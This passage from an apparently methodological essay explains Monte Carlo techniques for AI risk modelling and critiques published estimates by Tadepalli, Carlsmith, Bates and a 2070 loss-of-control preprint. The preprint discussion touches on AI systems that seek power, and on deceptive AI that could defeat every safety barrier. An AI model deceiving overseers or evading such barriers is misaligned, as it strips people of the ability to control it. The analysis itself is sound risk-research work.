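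Drawing more samples does not narrow the uncertainty interval. In the response-window example, the ratio of C to D has a 90 percent range of 0.48 to 4.7, meaning that the cheater might catch up in about half the time the other country needs or in almost five times as long. A larger ensemble estimates the ends of this range more precisely, but the range stays as wide. It would narrow only if someone learned more about C or D. A success rate reported as "72 percent, plus or minus 0.1" can therefore give a false impression of confidence. The 0.1 covers only sampling error, and widening the two parameters' ranges lowered the same rate to 61 percent.

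OIML recommends running batches of at least 10,000 draws until the results settle, rather than fixing N in advance. After each batch, the analyst calculates the standard deviation of the average across batches and stops when twice that value is below a chosen tolerance. About four batches should be enough to make the response-window example accurate to half a percentage point. The ends of an uncertainty interval usually take longer to settle than the average, especially for a wide interval, because few draws fall near them. The extra draws hardly matter for a simple model, since even in 2008 an ordinary computer could do a million in a few seconds.

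### Rare outcomes

Ten thousand draws are enough to estimate a success rate of 72 percent precisely, but not a risk of 0.1 percent. At that risk, they would produce about 10 catastrophes, with a sampling error of 3.2, or 32 percent of the estimate. The count could easily be 4 or 17 by chance, which would make the estimated risk 0.04 or 0.17 percent. If 10,000 draws produced no catastrophes, the risk could still be as high as 0.03 percent, since a risk of that size would produce none about 5 percent of the time.

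For a rare outcome, the error relative to its probability p is more informative than the error in percentage points. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) gives this relative error as √((1 − p)/p) for a single draw. With N draws, it is divided by √N, so the number of draws needed for a given relative error is roughly proportional to 1/p. A relative error of 10 percent takes about 100,000 draws for a risk of 0.1 percent, and about 100 million for a risk of one in a million.

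The simplest remedy is to stop simulating chance events whose probabilities the model already specifies. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 25 percent chance of success. A program could simulate each step at random and count the successful attacks, which would be about 10 in 10,000. Or it could multiply the five probabilities to get 0.098 percent. Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities in their cyber models, so their results vary between draws only because the probabilities are uncertain. If the product's standard deviation across draws is about as large as its average, 10,000 draws give a relative error of 1 percent, compared with 32 percent from counting successful attacks.

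This also works for outcomes that aren't rare. In the response-window example, a program could draw only C and calculate the probability that D is shorter than C. That probability is 30 percent for a catch-up time of 6 months, 66 percent for 10 months and 98 percent for 24 months. The average of these probabilities over 1,000 draws is still about 72 percent, but its sampling error is 0.67 percentage points instead of 1.4. Matching that precision by counting successes would take about 4,500 draws.

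Importance sampling is more powerful and easier to get wrong. The analyst draws from a distribution that produces the rare outcome often, then corrects for the change in distribution. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimate. If p(x) is the original probability density and q(x) the new one, each draw x that produces the outcome counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. On average, this estimate equals the true probability for any q that can produce every case of the outcome that p can.

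In the response-window example, detection and response take longer than 45 months in about 0.1 percent of draws. The analyst can move the median of D's distribution from 8 months to 45, keeping its width on the log scale, so that half the draws exceed 45 months. Because the new distribution produces such long delays far too often, a draw at exactly 45 months gets a weight of 0.0082, and one at 60 months gets 0.0016. The weighted average is again about 0.1 percent, but 10,000 draws now give a relative error of about 2 percent, which plain sampling would need roughly 3 million draws to match.

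Analysts run into trouble with the proviso about q. Suppose inspectors never find 10 percent of violations. A log-normal distribution can't produce an infinite delay, so importance sampling with the distribution above would miss all these cases and still put the risk near 0.1 percent, when the true figure would be slightly over 10 percent. Analysts couldn't detect the mistake from the output, because the weights would look stable. A less extreme version occurs when q makes some cases possible but very unlikely. The estimate is then too low in most ensembles and far too high in the few that include one of these cases. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes the method as using available information about the rare event to place samples where it occurs. The analyst may not have that information for a model with many parameters and several routes to catastrophe, and running a plain ensemble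 is a sensible way to start looking for it.

A precise estimate of a small risk also depends on the tail of a distribution, and the expert may never have thought about that tail. If the expert's range of 3.2 to 20 months for D is really an 80 percent range, the chance of a delay beyond 45 months is 0.8 percent, eight times the original figure. For most AI risks this seems a bigger problem than sampling error, and importance sampling doesn't help with it.

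### Spreading the draws more evenly

Random draws form clusters and leave gaps, so when each run takes an hour, it is worth spreading the draws more evenly. Latin hypercube sampling does this by dividing each parameter's distribution into N slices of equal probability and taking one value from each slice. It then shuffles each parameter's values and combines them into N draws, so that every slice of every parameter appears exactly once.

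In the response-window example, 1,000 draws chosen by Latin hypercube sampling would contain one catch-up time from the lowest thousandth of C's distribution, one from the next thousandth, and so on. The sampling error falls from 1.4 points to about 0.85. The method removes nearly all the error that comes from each parameter acting alone, but not the error from combinations, because it doesn't control which values of C are paired with which values of D. It therefore helps little in estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe that requires an unusual combination of several parameter values.

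Quasi-random sampling (or quasi-Monte Carlo) also spreads the combinations evenly, by replacing random numbers with a fixed sequence designed to fill the space. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015) compares the methods using Sobol' sequences, the most common kind. With two parameters, the first 16 points of a Sobol' sequence fall one in each cell of a four-by-four grid, whereas standard Latin hypercube sampling leaves some cells empty and puts several points in others.

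In theory, the error of quasi-random sampling falls almost in proportion to 1/N, while that of plain sampling falls in proportion to 1/√N. A hundred times as many draws would therefore cut the error by a factor of nearly 100 instead of 10. With many parameters, that faster rate may not appear until N is impractically large. Quasi-random sampling still often does better than plain sampling, because usually only a few parameters matter much. The theory also assumes a reasonably smooth output. A success rate averages results that jump from 0 to 1 where C equals D, so the gain tends to be smaller than for an average cost or date.

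Kucherenko and colleagues found that Sobol' sequences generally performed best on functions with known answers. Latin hypercube sampling sometimes beat them, but only for certain types of function and small numbers of draws. The researchers consider quasi-random sampling the safest choice when the analyst doesn't know what type of function the model is.

The analyst can't use the formula √(p(1 − p)/N) with either method, because it assumes independent draws and would overstate the error in most cases. Analysts usually estimate the error by repeating the whole design, say 20 times with different shuffles, and seeing how much the success rates vary. A Sobol' sequence is fixed, so each repetition needs a random shift or scrambling. For a model that runs in a fraction of a second, plain sampling with more draws is simpler and just as good.

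### Two loops for parameters and chance

The response-window example treats all the spread in D as parameter uncertainty, but an analyst can separate ignorance about the inspectors from luck by using two loops. The outer loop draws the parameters. For each draw, the inner loop runs the model many times with different chance events and calculates a success rate. The output is a distribution of these success rates.

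Suppose half the variance of D's logarithm comes from luck and the other half from ignorance of how long these inspectors typically take. The outer loop draws C and the inspectors' typical time, and the inner loop draws the variation due to luck. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

| Luck's share of the variance in D | 5th percentile of success rates | Median | 95th percentile | Average |
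|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Half | 8% | 85% | over 99.9% | 72% |
| All | 30% | 77% | 98% | 72% |

The average is the same in every row, so an analyst who wants only the overall success rate doesn't need two loops. One run for each draw of the parameters is enough, and more efficient. When half the variance is luck, 10,000 single runs have a sampling error of 0.45 points. The same number of runs split into 100 outer draws with 100 inner runs each has an error of about 3.1 points, because it covers only 100 sets of parameters.

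Two loops are useful when someone needs to know how much of the uncertainty further research could resolve. Better information about the inspectors would narrow the distribution of success rates, but it would not reduce the variation due to chance. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) makes this point about risk analysis in general, where the method is called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo. In one of its examples, contamination of farm-pasteurised milk with dangerous bacteria varies within a population, and analysts are also unsure how large that variation is. A regulator may want to reduce the uncertainty about the size of the variation before making a decision.

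The distinction also matters when several events share the same parameters. If a country breaks the agreement twice, with the same inspectors and catch-up time, the chance of a timely response to both violations is 61 percent when half the variance is luck. Redrawing all the parameters for the second violation would give 52 percent, which is too low because inspectors who were quick the first time are probably good and will probably be quick again.

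Engineers often face uncertainty from both ignorance and chance. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes a two-loop option in the software toolkit Dakota that can use Latin hypercube sampling for the outer loop. Dakota can show the results as a probability box, a chart in which the probability curves from all the outer draws form a band. The width of the band reflects ignorance, and the slope of each curve reflects chance.

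The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 1,000 outer draws with 1,000 inner runs each require a million runs. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) notes that standard designs use each set of inner runs for only one set of parameters. Its method reuses those runs for other sets of parameters, with weights like those in importance sampling. Using fewer inner runs also reduces computation, but it makes the results look more spread out than they are. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) explains that the inner average is only an estimate of the true value for those parameters. With 25 inner runs, the estimate of a true success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and this noise widens the distribution.

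Sometimes a formula can replace the inner loop. In Gan's model, for example, a single run gives a probability of catastrophe, so repeating the run with many sets of parameters would produce a distribution of probabilities.

### A software intelligence explosion in 200,000 draws

Tadepalli's model of AI research needs only one loop and plain random sampling, because it has no chance events and each run is two short calculations. The outcome, a software-driven intelligence explosion, has no cutoff date because the model determines whether growth eventually accelerates, not when.

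An explosion requires both the efficiency ratio and the capability ratio to exceed one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and total research hardly grows. Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers at leading AI companies and calculates the ratios as follows:

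efficiency ratio = efficiency growth / research input growth

capability ratio = (tail index × software share × time-horizon growth) / ((1 − substitution elasticity) × research input growth)

An efficiency ratio of 1.07 means each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

The capability ratio is more complicated because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The tail index is how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At the best guess of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The software share removes the growth that came from more computing power. The substitution elasticity is how well progress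 on some tasks makes up for slow progress on others. At zero, the slowest task limits overall progress.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, log points a year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| Research input growth, log points a year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, log points a year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| Software share | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
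| Tail index | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| Substitution elasticity | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. The best guess for the tail index is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and including tasks of one to four hours lowers it to 0.52. Nobody has estimated the substitution elasticity the model uses, so its range comes from models of the wider economy and related estimates.

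Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency ratio exceeded one in 56 percent of the draws, and the capability ratio in 85 percent. Both exceeded one in 49 percent, which is the share of draws with an explosion. The capability ratio alone exceeded one in 37 percent, the efficiency ratio alone in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. The 49 percent figure has a sampling error of only 0.11 percentage points, but Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

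The 56 percent is easy to check by hand. The logarithm of efficiency growth is normal, with a mean of ln 0.92, or −0.083, and a standard deviation of 0.40. The logarithm of research input growth is uniform between ln 0.64 and ln 1.15, so its mean is −0.153 and its standard deviation is the width of that range divided by √12, or 0.169. The logarithm of the efficiency ratio is the first logarithm minus the second, so its mean is 0.07 and its standard deviation is √(0.40² + 0.169²), or 0.43. The ratio exceeds one when its logarithm exceeds zero, and zero is 0.16 standard deviations below the mean. Treating the difference as normal gives a 56 percent probability that the ratio exceeds one. The same method gives 86 percent for the capability ratio, close to the simulated 85.

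With the best guesses, the smaller of the two ratios is the efficiency ratio, at 1.07. Across the draws, the median of the smaller ratio is 0.99. This is lower because the capability ratio is the smaller one in 20 percent of the draws, partly because it varies widely and partly because its median is only 2.01. The efficiency ratio is above one in 56 percent of the draws, but this includes the 7 percent of draws in which the capability ratio is not. Both ratios therefore exceed one in 49 percent of the draws, just under half, which puts the median of the smaller ratio just under one.

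If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in 0.56 × 0.85, or about 48 percent, of the draws. The simulated share is slightly higher because research input growth appears in both ratios, so a draw with slow input growth raises both.

A more serious concern is that the distribution for efficiency growth may not represent the evidence well. Tadepalli combined four estimates, in log points a year: 1.17 from the falling price of running AI models, 0.99 from the training of language models, 0.92 from image recognition, and 0.09 from language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale. The price-based estimate has a weight of one half and the others one sixth each. The log-normal distribution has its median at the weighted average, 0.92, and 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below that. The 200,000 draws probably include none that low, even though the estimate helped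 determine the average.

If each draw instead used one of the four estimates, picked at random with the same weights, and that estimate's own spread, the share of draws with an efficiency ratio above one would rise only slightly, to about 57 percent by the same hand calculation. But the share would be about 74 percent among draws that used the price estimate and practically zero among those that used the lowest estimate.

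The lowest estimate deserves some attention because a software-driven explosion, by definition, gets no additional hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that past software progress came while computing power was growing rapidly, and that some improvements, such as the transformer architecture, give large gains only at large scale. If much of the measured progress depended on that growth, efficiency might improve more slowly once hardware stopped growing. The paper also notes that running costs are the most direct guide to how many automated researchers a given amount of hardware can support, whereas existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from training costs. Nobody knows how similar the two are, so there is a case for giving the price-based estimate more weight, even though it rests on only a few models.

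## Parameters that depend on each other

A simulation that draws each parameter separately assumes that the parameters are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one would not help an analyst predict the others. This assumption is easy to overlook because most software draws parameters independently by default, but it can change a result as much as the width of a parameter's range does.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each step is 0.5, but the average probability of both steps happening depends on how the two values go together:

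| How the two probabilities vary | Pairs that can occur | Average joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | all four, equally often | 25% |
| Together | 0.1 with 0.1, 0.9 with 0.9 | 41% |
| Oppositely | 0.1 with 0.9, 0.9 with 0.1 | 9% |

The average product of two probabilities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Each standard deviation here is 0.4, so the average joint probability is 0.25 + 0.16 × correlation. Correlation has a larger effect in longer chains. With six such steps, the average joint probability is 1.6 percent if the step probabilities are independent and 27 percent if they move together.

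Carlsmith and others state each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. This handles the dependence for a single best guess, if the forecaster takes the condition into account. When the two probabilities move together, the first step happening is evidence that both are 0.9, so the chance of the second step given the first is 0.41/0.5, or 82 percent. Multiplying 50 percent by 82 percent gives the correct chance of both steps happening, 41 percent. An analyst who instead gives the second step a distribution averaging 50 percent has to correlate the two probabilities when sampling them.

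### Why positive correlation can lower a risk

In the response-window example, the agreement succeeds if ln C − ln D is above zero. The mean of this difference is 0.405 whatever the correlation between ln C and ln D, but a higher correlation reduces its variance, which is 0.421² + 0.557² − 2 × correlation × 0.421 × 0.557.

| Correlation between ln C and ln D | Standard deviation of the difference | Success rate |
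|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.88 | 68% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 72% |
| +0.6 | 0.45 | 81% |

Positive correlation raises the risk in the chain, because a high probability at one step adds more risk when the next one is high too. But it lowers the risk that the agreement fails. The agreement fails when detection and response are slow compared with catch-up. With a positive correlation, a slow response tends to come with a slow catch-up, so the other country often still has enough time.

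This result depends on which of the two times has the shorter median. If the medians were reversed, with 8 months for C and 12 for D, a correlation of +0.6 would lower the success rate from 28 to 19 percent. Positive correlation makes the difference between the two times more predictable, which raises the success rate only if the typical difference is favourable.

The effect also differs when any one of several routes is enough for a catastrophe. With two routes whose probabilities are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average chance of at least one catastrophe is 75 percent if the probabilities are independent, 59 percent if they move together and 91 percent if they move oppositely. Ignoring correlation can therefore overstate or understate risk.

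The correlation between C and D could be positive or negative. A small secret programme would probably be slow to catch up and hard to find, which suggests a positive correlation. But a very capable government might catch up quickly and hide well, which suggests a negative one.

### Where dependence comes from

The simplest source of dependence is a shared input, such as the growth in research staff, which is the denominator in both of Tadepalli's ratios. Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, arguing that they come from unrelated data sources. That is a good reason to think the measurement errors are unrelated, but the quantities themselves may still be related. If algorithmic progress slowed, for instance, both AI efficiency and the length of tasks AI can do would probably grow more slowly.

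Parameters can also have a common cause. If alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) is hard, developers are more likely to build unsafe systems, less likely to notice the problem in testing, and less likely to correct it after deployment. A model with a separate probability for each of these steps should usually correlate those probabilities.

Safety measures can share a weakness in the same way. *What are the odds?* (2025) points out that a model may count four layers of safety when there are effectively only two. It draws a comparison with Covid, when governments controlled borders and the isolation of arrivals, households limited contact at home, and individuals wore masks and washed their hands. This protection was robust partly because the three groups acted independently. If each layer fails 20 percent of the time, four independent layers fail together in 0.16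 percent of cases, but two fail together in 4 percent, 25 times as often.

Finally, the estimates may be correlated because of the experts who give them rather than any link between the parameters themselves. An expert who is pessimistic about AI may give a high probability at every step, and an optimistic one may give low probabilities throughout. This could reflect a coherent view about alignment or just temperament, and the estimates alone don't show which.

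### Putting dependence into the draws

If the analyst can name the common cause, it's usually best to add it to the model. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, each step has an 80 percent chance of being assigned a probability of 0.9 and a 20 percent chance of being assigned 0.1. If it's easy, the chances are reversed. The program draws the difficulty first and then the two steps' probabilities. The average probability that both steps happen is 31 percent, and the correlation between their probabilities is 0.36. The analyst doesn't have to estimate that correlation, and experts can argue about the difficulty of alignment more easily than about a correlation coefficient.

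Otherwise, the analyst can specify a correlation for each pair of parameters. For C and D, the program draws two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution and calculates:

ln C = 2.485 + 0.421 z₁

ln D = 2.079 + 0.557 (0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂)

The 0.6 is the correlation, and the 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²), which keeps the spread of D unchanged. Earlier, random numbers of 0.90 and 0.35 gave 20.6 months for C and 6.5 for D. With the correlation, D rises to 10.3 months, because a long catch-up time now tends to come with a long delay.

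Experts rarely think in correlations, so it's better to ask a conditional question. The analyst can ask an expert whether their median of 8 months for D would change if catch-up took 24 months. An answer of 14 months implies a correlation of about 0.6, and an answer of 8 months implies no correlation.

With more than two parameters, the correlations form a matrix and must be consistent with each other. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Estimating each pair separately can easily produce an inconsistent matrix, so *The Iman-Conover Method*, a guide from the aggregate software project, advises checking an estimated matrix before using it.

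The formula for D works because D's logarithm is normal. Combining other distributions this way changes their shapes. It also breaks a Latin hypercube sample, because the new values no longer fall one in each slice. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, solved both problems by changing only which values are paired. For example, five catch-up times of 7, 10, 12, 15 and 20 months can be paired with five detection and response times of 4, 6, 8, 11 and 16 months. All five draws succeed when the lists are paired in order, but only three succeed when the second list is reversed, even though the values are the same.

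The procedure controls the rank correlation, which is the correlation between the positions of the values when sorted, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. It has four steps:

1. Draw all the values for each parameter as if the parameters were independent.
2. Make a table with one column per parameter, each containing the numbers 1 to N in random order.
3. Combine the columns, with weights calculated from the target matrix, so that they have the intended correlations. The weights also correct for any correlation that the random orders had by chance.
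4. Rearrange each parameter's values into the same order as its column in the table.

In Iman and Conover's tests with a target rank correlation of 0.75, the average was 0.72 with 15 draws and 0.74 with 100. They also applied the method to a 15-input model of buried radioactive waste. With 100 draws, all 105 pairwise correlations were within 0.036 of their targets.

How often two parameters are extreme together depends not only on their correlation but also on their copula, the part of a joint distribution that links the separate distributions. Perrier describes how to sample from the common Gaussian copula by drawing correlated normal values, converting each to its percentile, and taking the value at that percentile of the parameter's own distribution. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.6, if one parameter is in its top 5 percent, the other is too about 31 percent of the time.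 For the top 0.1 percent, the figure is about 10 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero further into the tail. With a t copula that has the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 37 percent. The Clayton copula links low values more strongly, and the Gumbel copula links high ones. The choice of copula matters most for disasters that require several extreme values at once, but there are usually too few data on these cases to make that choice.

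A correlation can also fail to capture the relationship the analyst intends. In Perrier's hypothetical warehouse, a Gaussian copula links the forecast error to the time needed to pick goods, because large overstocks and large understocks both slow picking. But these errors have opposite signs, so a positive correlation makes picking slower for one and faster for the other. Linking picking time to the absolute value of the error would fit the explanation better.

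### Sampling whole experts

Taking each draw from a single expert, as Murray and colleagues did, preserves the dependence between that expert's answers. This can change the result substantially. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a survey on Carlsmith's six steps and combined answers from different respondents at random, which gave an average risk of 9.6 percent. When readers questioned the assumption of independence, Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, and the average rose to 17.3 percent.

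Correlation probably doesn't explain all of this increase, because the geometric mean also rose, from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. The geometric mean is calculated from the average logarithm. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on correlation, so mixing the answers should have left the geometric mean about the same. Some respondents skipped questions, which may account for much of the rise in the geometric mean.

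Mixing different experts' answers can be reasonable if the experts differ mainly in temperament, because it keeps an expert's general pessimism from being counted six times. It also produces many more combinations than there are experts. But if they disagree about something substantive, such as the difficulty of alignment, mixing removes the disagreement that matters most. Keeping each expert's answers together seems the safer default, though it captures only differences between experts. If an individual expert is unsure how hard alignment is, that expert's distributions need to be correlated too.

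### A 12.8 percent risk with a narrow interval

Treating parameters as independent can make a result look more certain than it is, as in a preprint from June 2026. The preprint estimates a 12.8 percent probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. Its model has six threats, including self-improving AI, deceptive AI and deliberate misuse, and two or three barriers against each. For deceptive AI, the most likely values are 20 percent for the threat and 60, 50 and 45 percent for the failure of its three barriers, which multiply to 2.7 percent. The model then adds up the results for the six threats.

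The researchers gave every input a triangular distribution and ran 1,000 iterations. They drew the inputs independently and list the independence of the barriers as one of their assumptions. Each threat's contribution has a standard deviation of about 20 percent of its average. In the total, however, high values for some threats tend to offset low values for others, which reduces the relative standard deviation to about 9 percent. Splitting the same total among more independent threats would narrow the interval further, even with no new information about AI.

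Hand calculations from the published inputs show how the interval depends on this assumption:

| How the inputs vary | Approximate 90 percent interval |
|---|---|
| All independently | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| Independently, but with one draw for each barrier that appears under several threats | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| All together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The first row is slightly wider than the published interval. The second row matters because some barriers, such as compute controls, appear under three threats, and it makes little sense for the same barrier to be strong against one threat and weak against another only because the values were drawn separately. The last row is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, in which moving just the six threat probabilities together from their lowest to their highest values raised the risk from 8.2 to 17.9 percent.

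The median stays at 12.8 percent in all these cases, and the average rises only to about 13.6 percent even when everything moves together. The estimate itself could change if the barriers' failures depend on each other, because multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that an AI that gets past one barrier is no more likely to get past the next. The preprint's notes give deception or subversion as a reason several barriers might fail, and an AI that is good at deceiving people might defeat them all. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the total would be about 39 percent.

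The researchers acknowledge that correlated failures could make the risk higher than their estimate, but they wrongly describe the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. The interval is narrow mostly because they assumed independence and used narrow input ranges, many of which they inferred from sources that don't state them.

### When nobody can estimate the correlation

For most AI risks there are no data for estimating a correlation, so the analyst can run the model with the lowest and highest correlations that seem plausible and report both results. In the response-window example, correlations of −0.6 and +0.6 would give 68 and 81 percent. Perfect negative and positive correlations would give 66 and 99.9 percent, but the upper figure requires the inspectors' delay to follow the cheater's progress almost exactly, which isn't believable.

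Sometimes the extremes can be calculated from the results without another run. In Tadepalli's simulation, the efficiency ratio exceeds one in 56 percent of the draws and the capability ratio in 85 percent. If those two shares are right, both ratios exceed one in at least 41 percent of the draws (56 + 85 − 100) and at most 56 percent. The reported share for both is 49 percent, so dependence between the two ratios can't change it by more than about eight percentage points.

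*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues more generally for giving two figures when ignorance matters more than randomness. Belief is the probability that the evidence gives to an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the probability that it gives against that outcome. If one side of a die is known to show stars, two are known not to, and three are unknown, the belief in stars is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The 41 and 56 percent are limits of this kind, but the 68 and 81 percent also depend on a judgment about which correlations are reasonable.

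A model with many parameters has too many pairs to test one by one, so it's more practical to group the parameters that share a cause and run the model twice for each group, once with its parameters varying independently and once with them varying together. If a treaty would be worth signing at both 68 and 81 percent, the negotiators don't need to know the correlation, but if it would be worth signing only above 75 percent, they need to find out whether the programmes that catch up fastest are also the hardest to detect.

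## Mean, median and the probability to use

In some models, such as Carlsmith's chain of steps and Gan's model of a pause, each draw produces a probability of catastrophe instead of a yes or no. The ensemble is then a distribution over probabilities, as in the two-loop design, but people who ask for "the risk" usually want one number. The distribution's mean, median and geometric mean can differ several-fold.

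In the response-window example, when luck accounts for half the variance in D, the success rates have a median of 85 percent and a mean of 72 percent, so the chance that the agreement fails is 15 percent by the median and 28 percent by the mean. A government that signs the agreement faces the 28 percent risk. The 15 percent figure means only that half the parameter sets give a risk below 15 percent, and it would stay the same if the other half gave a much higher risk.

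### Two equally likely worlds

Suppose an analyst considers two worlds equally likely, one with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe and the other with a 20 percent risk. The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 20)/2, or about 10 percent.

The geometric mean of the odds is much lower. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the two risks have odds of 0.001 and 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.0158, which converts back to a probability of 0.0158/1.0158, or 1.6 percent.

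The probability of catastrophe here is about 10 percent. Suppose there were 1,000 planets in this position. About 500 would be in the safer world, with half a catastrophe among them on average, and 500 would be in the more dangerous one, with about 100 catastrophes. In total, about 10 percent of the planets would have a catastrophe. An insurer that set its premiums by the 1.6 percent would collect too little to cover its claims.

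The same follows from expected value. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p, the expected loss is p × L. When p is uncertain, the expected loss is L times the mean of p. Someone who has to make a single decision, and can't find out which value of p is correct, therefore needs only the arithmetic mean. The mean is also the best forecast under the usual scoring rules for probabilities, including the Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome).

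### Why a chain of uncertain steps has a low median

Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 percent came from these six conditional probabilities:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at important tasks (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
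4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40 percent).
6. The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Uncertainty about steps like these lowers the median of the product. In an invented example, each of six steps has a probability that is equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent, independently of the others, so the average for each step is 60 percent.

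| Number of steps at 30 percent | Share of draws | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 53% |
| One | 9.4% | 18% |
| Two | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| Three | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| Four | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Five or six | 10.9% | 0.2% or less |

The mean risk is 4.7 percent, the same as if each of the six steps were known to have a probability of 60 percent. The median is 2.0 percent, and about two thirds of the draws are below the mean. The 11 percent of draws in which at most one step has a low probability contribute more than half of the mean.

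High and low values don't cancel out in a chain. A step with a probability of 1 percent caps the product at 1 percent, whereas a step with a probability of 100 percent leaves the product unchanged. The median therefore falls as the ranges widen, even if the mean doesn't change.

### The survey behind the 1.6 percent

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates first posted in 2022 under the pseudonym Froolow, centres on this effect. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The Fund's central estimate for the probability of a catastrophe from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was 15 percent, and it had said that a figure below 3 percent would greatly change its plans.

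Bates looked for published models that gave a probability for every step to catastrophe and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews of it that gave different numbers for the same steps. The contest's question was slightly different, so Bates surveyed readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that someone had invented AGI, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

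| Step, conditional on those above | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
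| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

All the averages in the table are geometric means of odds. Before averaging, Bates changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent, because those extremes don't have usable odds.

The simulation then made 5,000 draws, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds across these draws, 1.6 percent. Just over half the draws had a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent had a risk of at least 50 percent. Bates concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

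The arithmetic mean of the same draws was 9.6 percent. Finding it doesn't require a simulation, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The arithmetic means of the six columns of answers multiply to 9.7 percent.

This also shows that uncertainty didn't cause the drop from 18.7 to 1.6 percent in the way the essay suggests. Both figures were calculated with the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme probabilities more weight than the arithmetic mean does. Many respondents thought some steps almost certain, which raised the averages for those steps and made their product 18.7 percent instead of 9.7. Many of the draws were close to zero, which lowered their average from 9.6 percent to 1.6.

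### The argument and the objections

The case for the headline rests on four premises:

1. A catastrophe requires all six steps.
2. The uncertainty about each step is wide and independent of the uncertainty about the others.
3. The draws represent worlds we might live in.
4. The geometric mean of the odds is the best single summary of the draws.

Critics of the requirement for all six steps argued that AI could cause a catastrophe by many routes, so avoiding one might be what takes a long run of successes. They also suspected that people underrate the later steps in a long chain, because it's hard to imagine fully that all the earlier ones have happened. Bates replied that anyone who prefers a different structure should publish a model with numbers. Merging the six steps into four removed some of the lowest risks but hardly changed the geometric mean. (A second essay by Bates deals with structure.)

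The respondents' own answers suggest that the chain does lower the estimate. The table shows their direct estimates alongside the earlier results for mixed and unmixed answers.

| How the survey gives a risk | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's direct estimate of the risk | 23.2% | not published |

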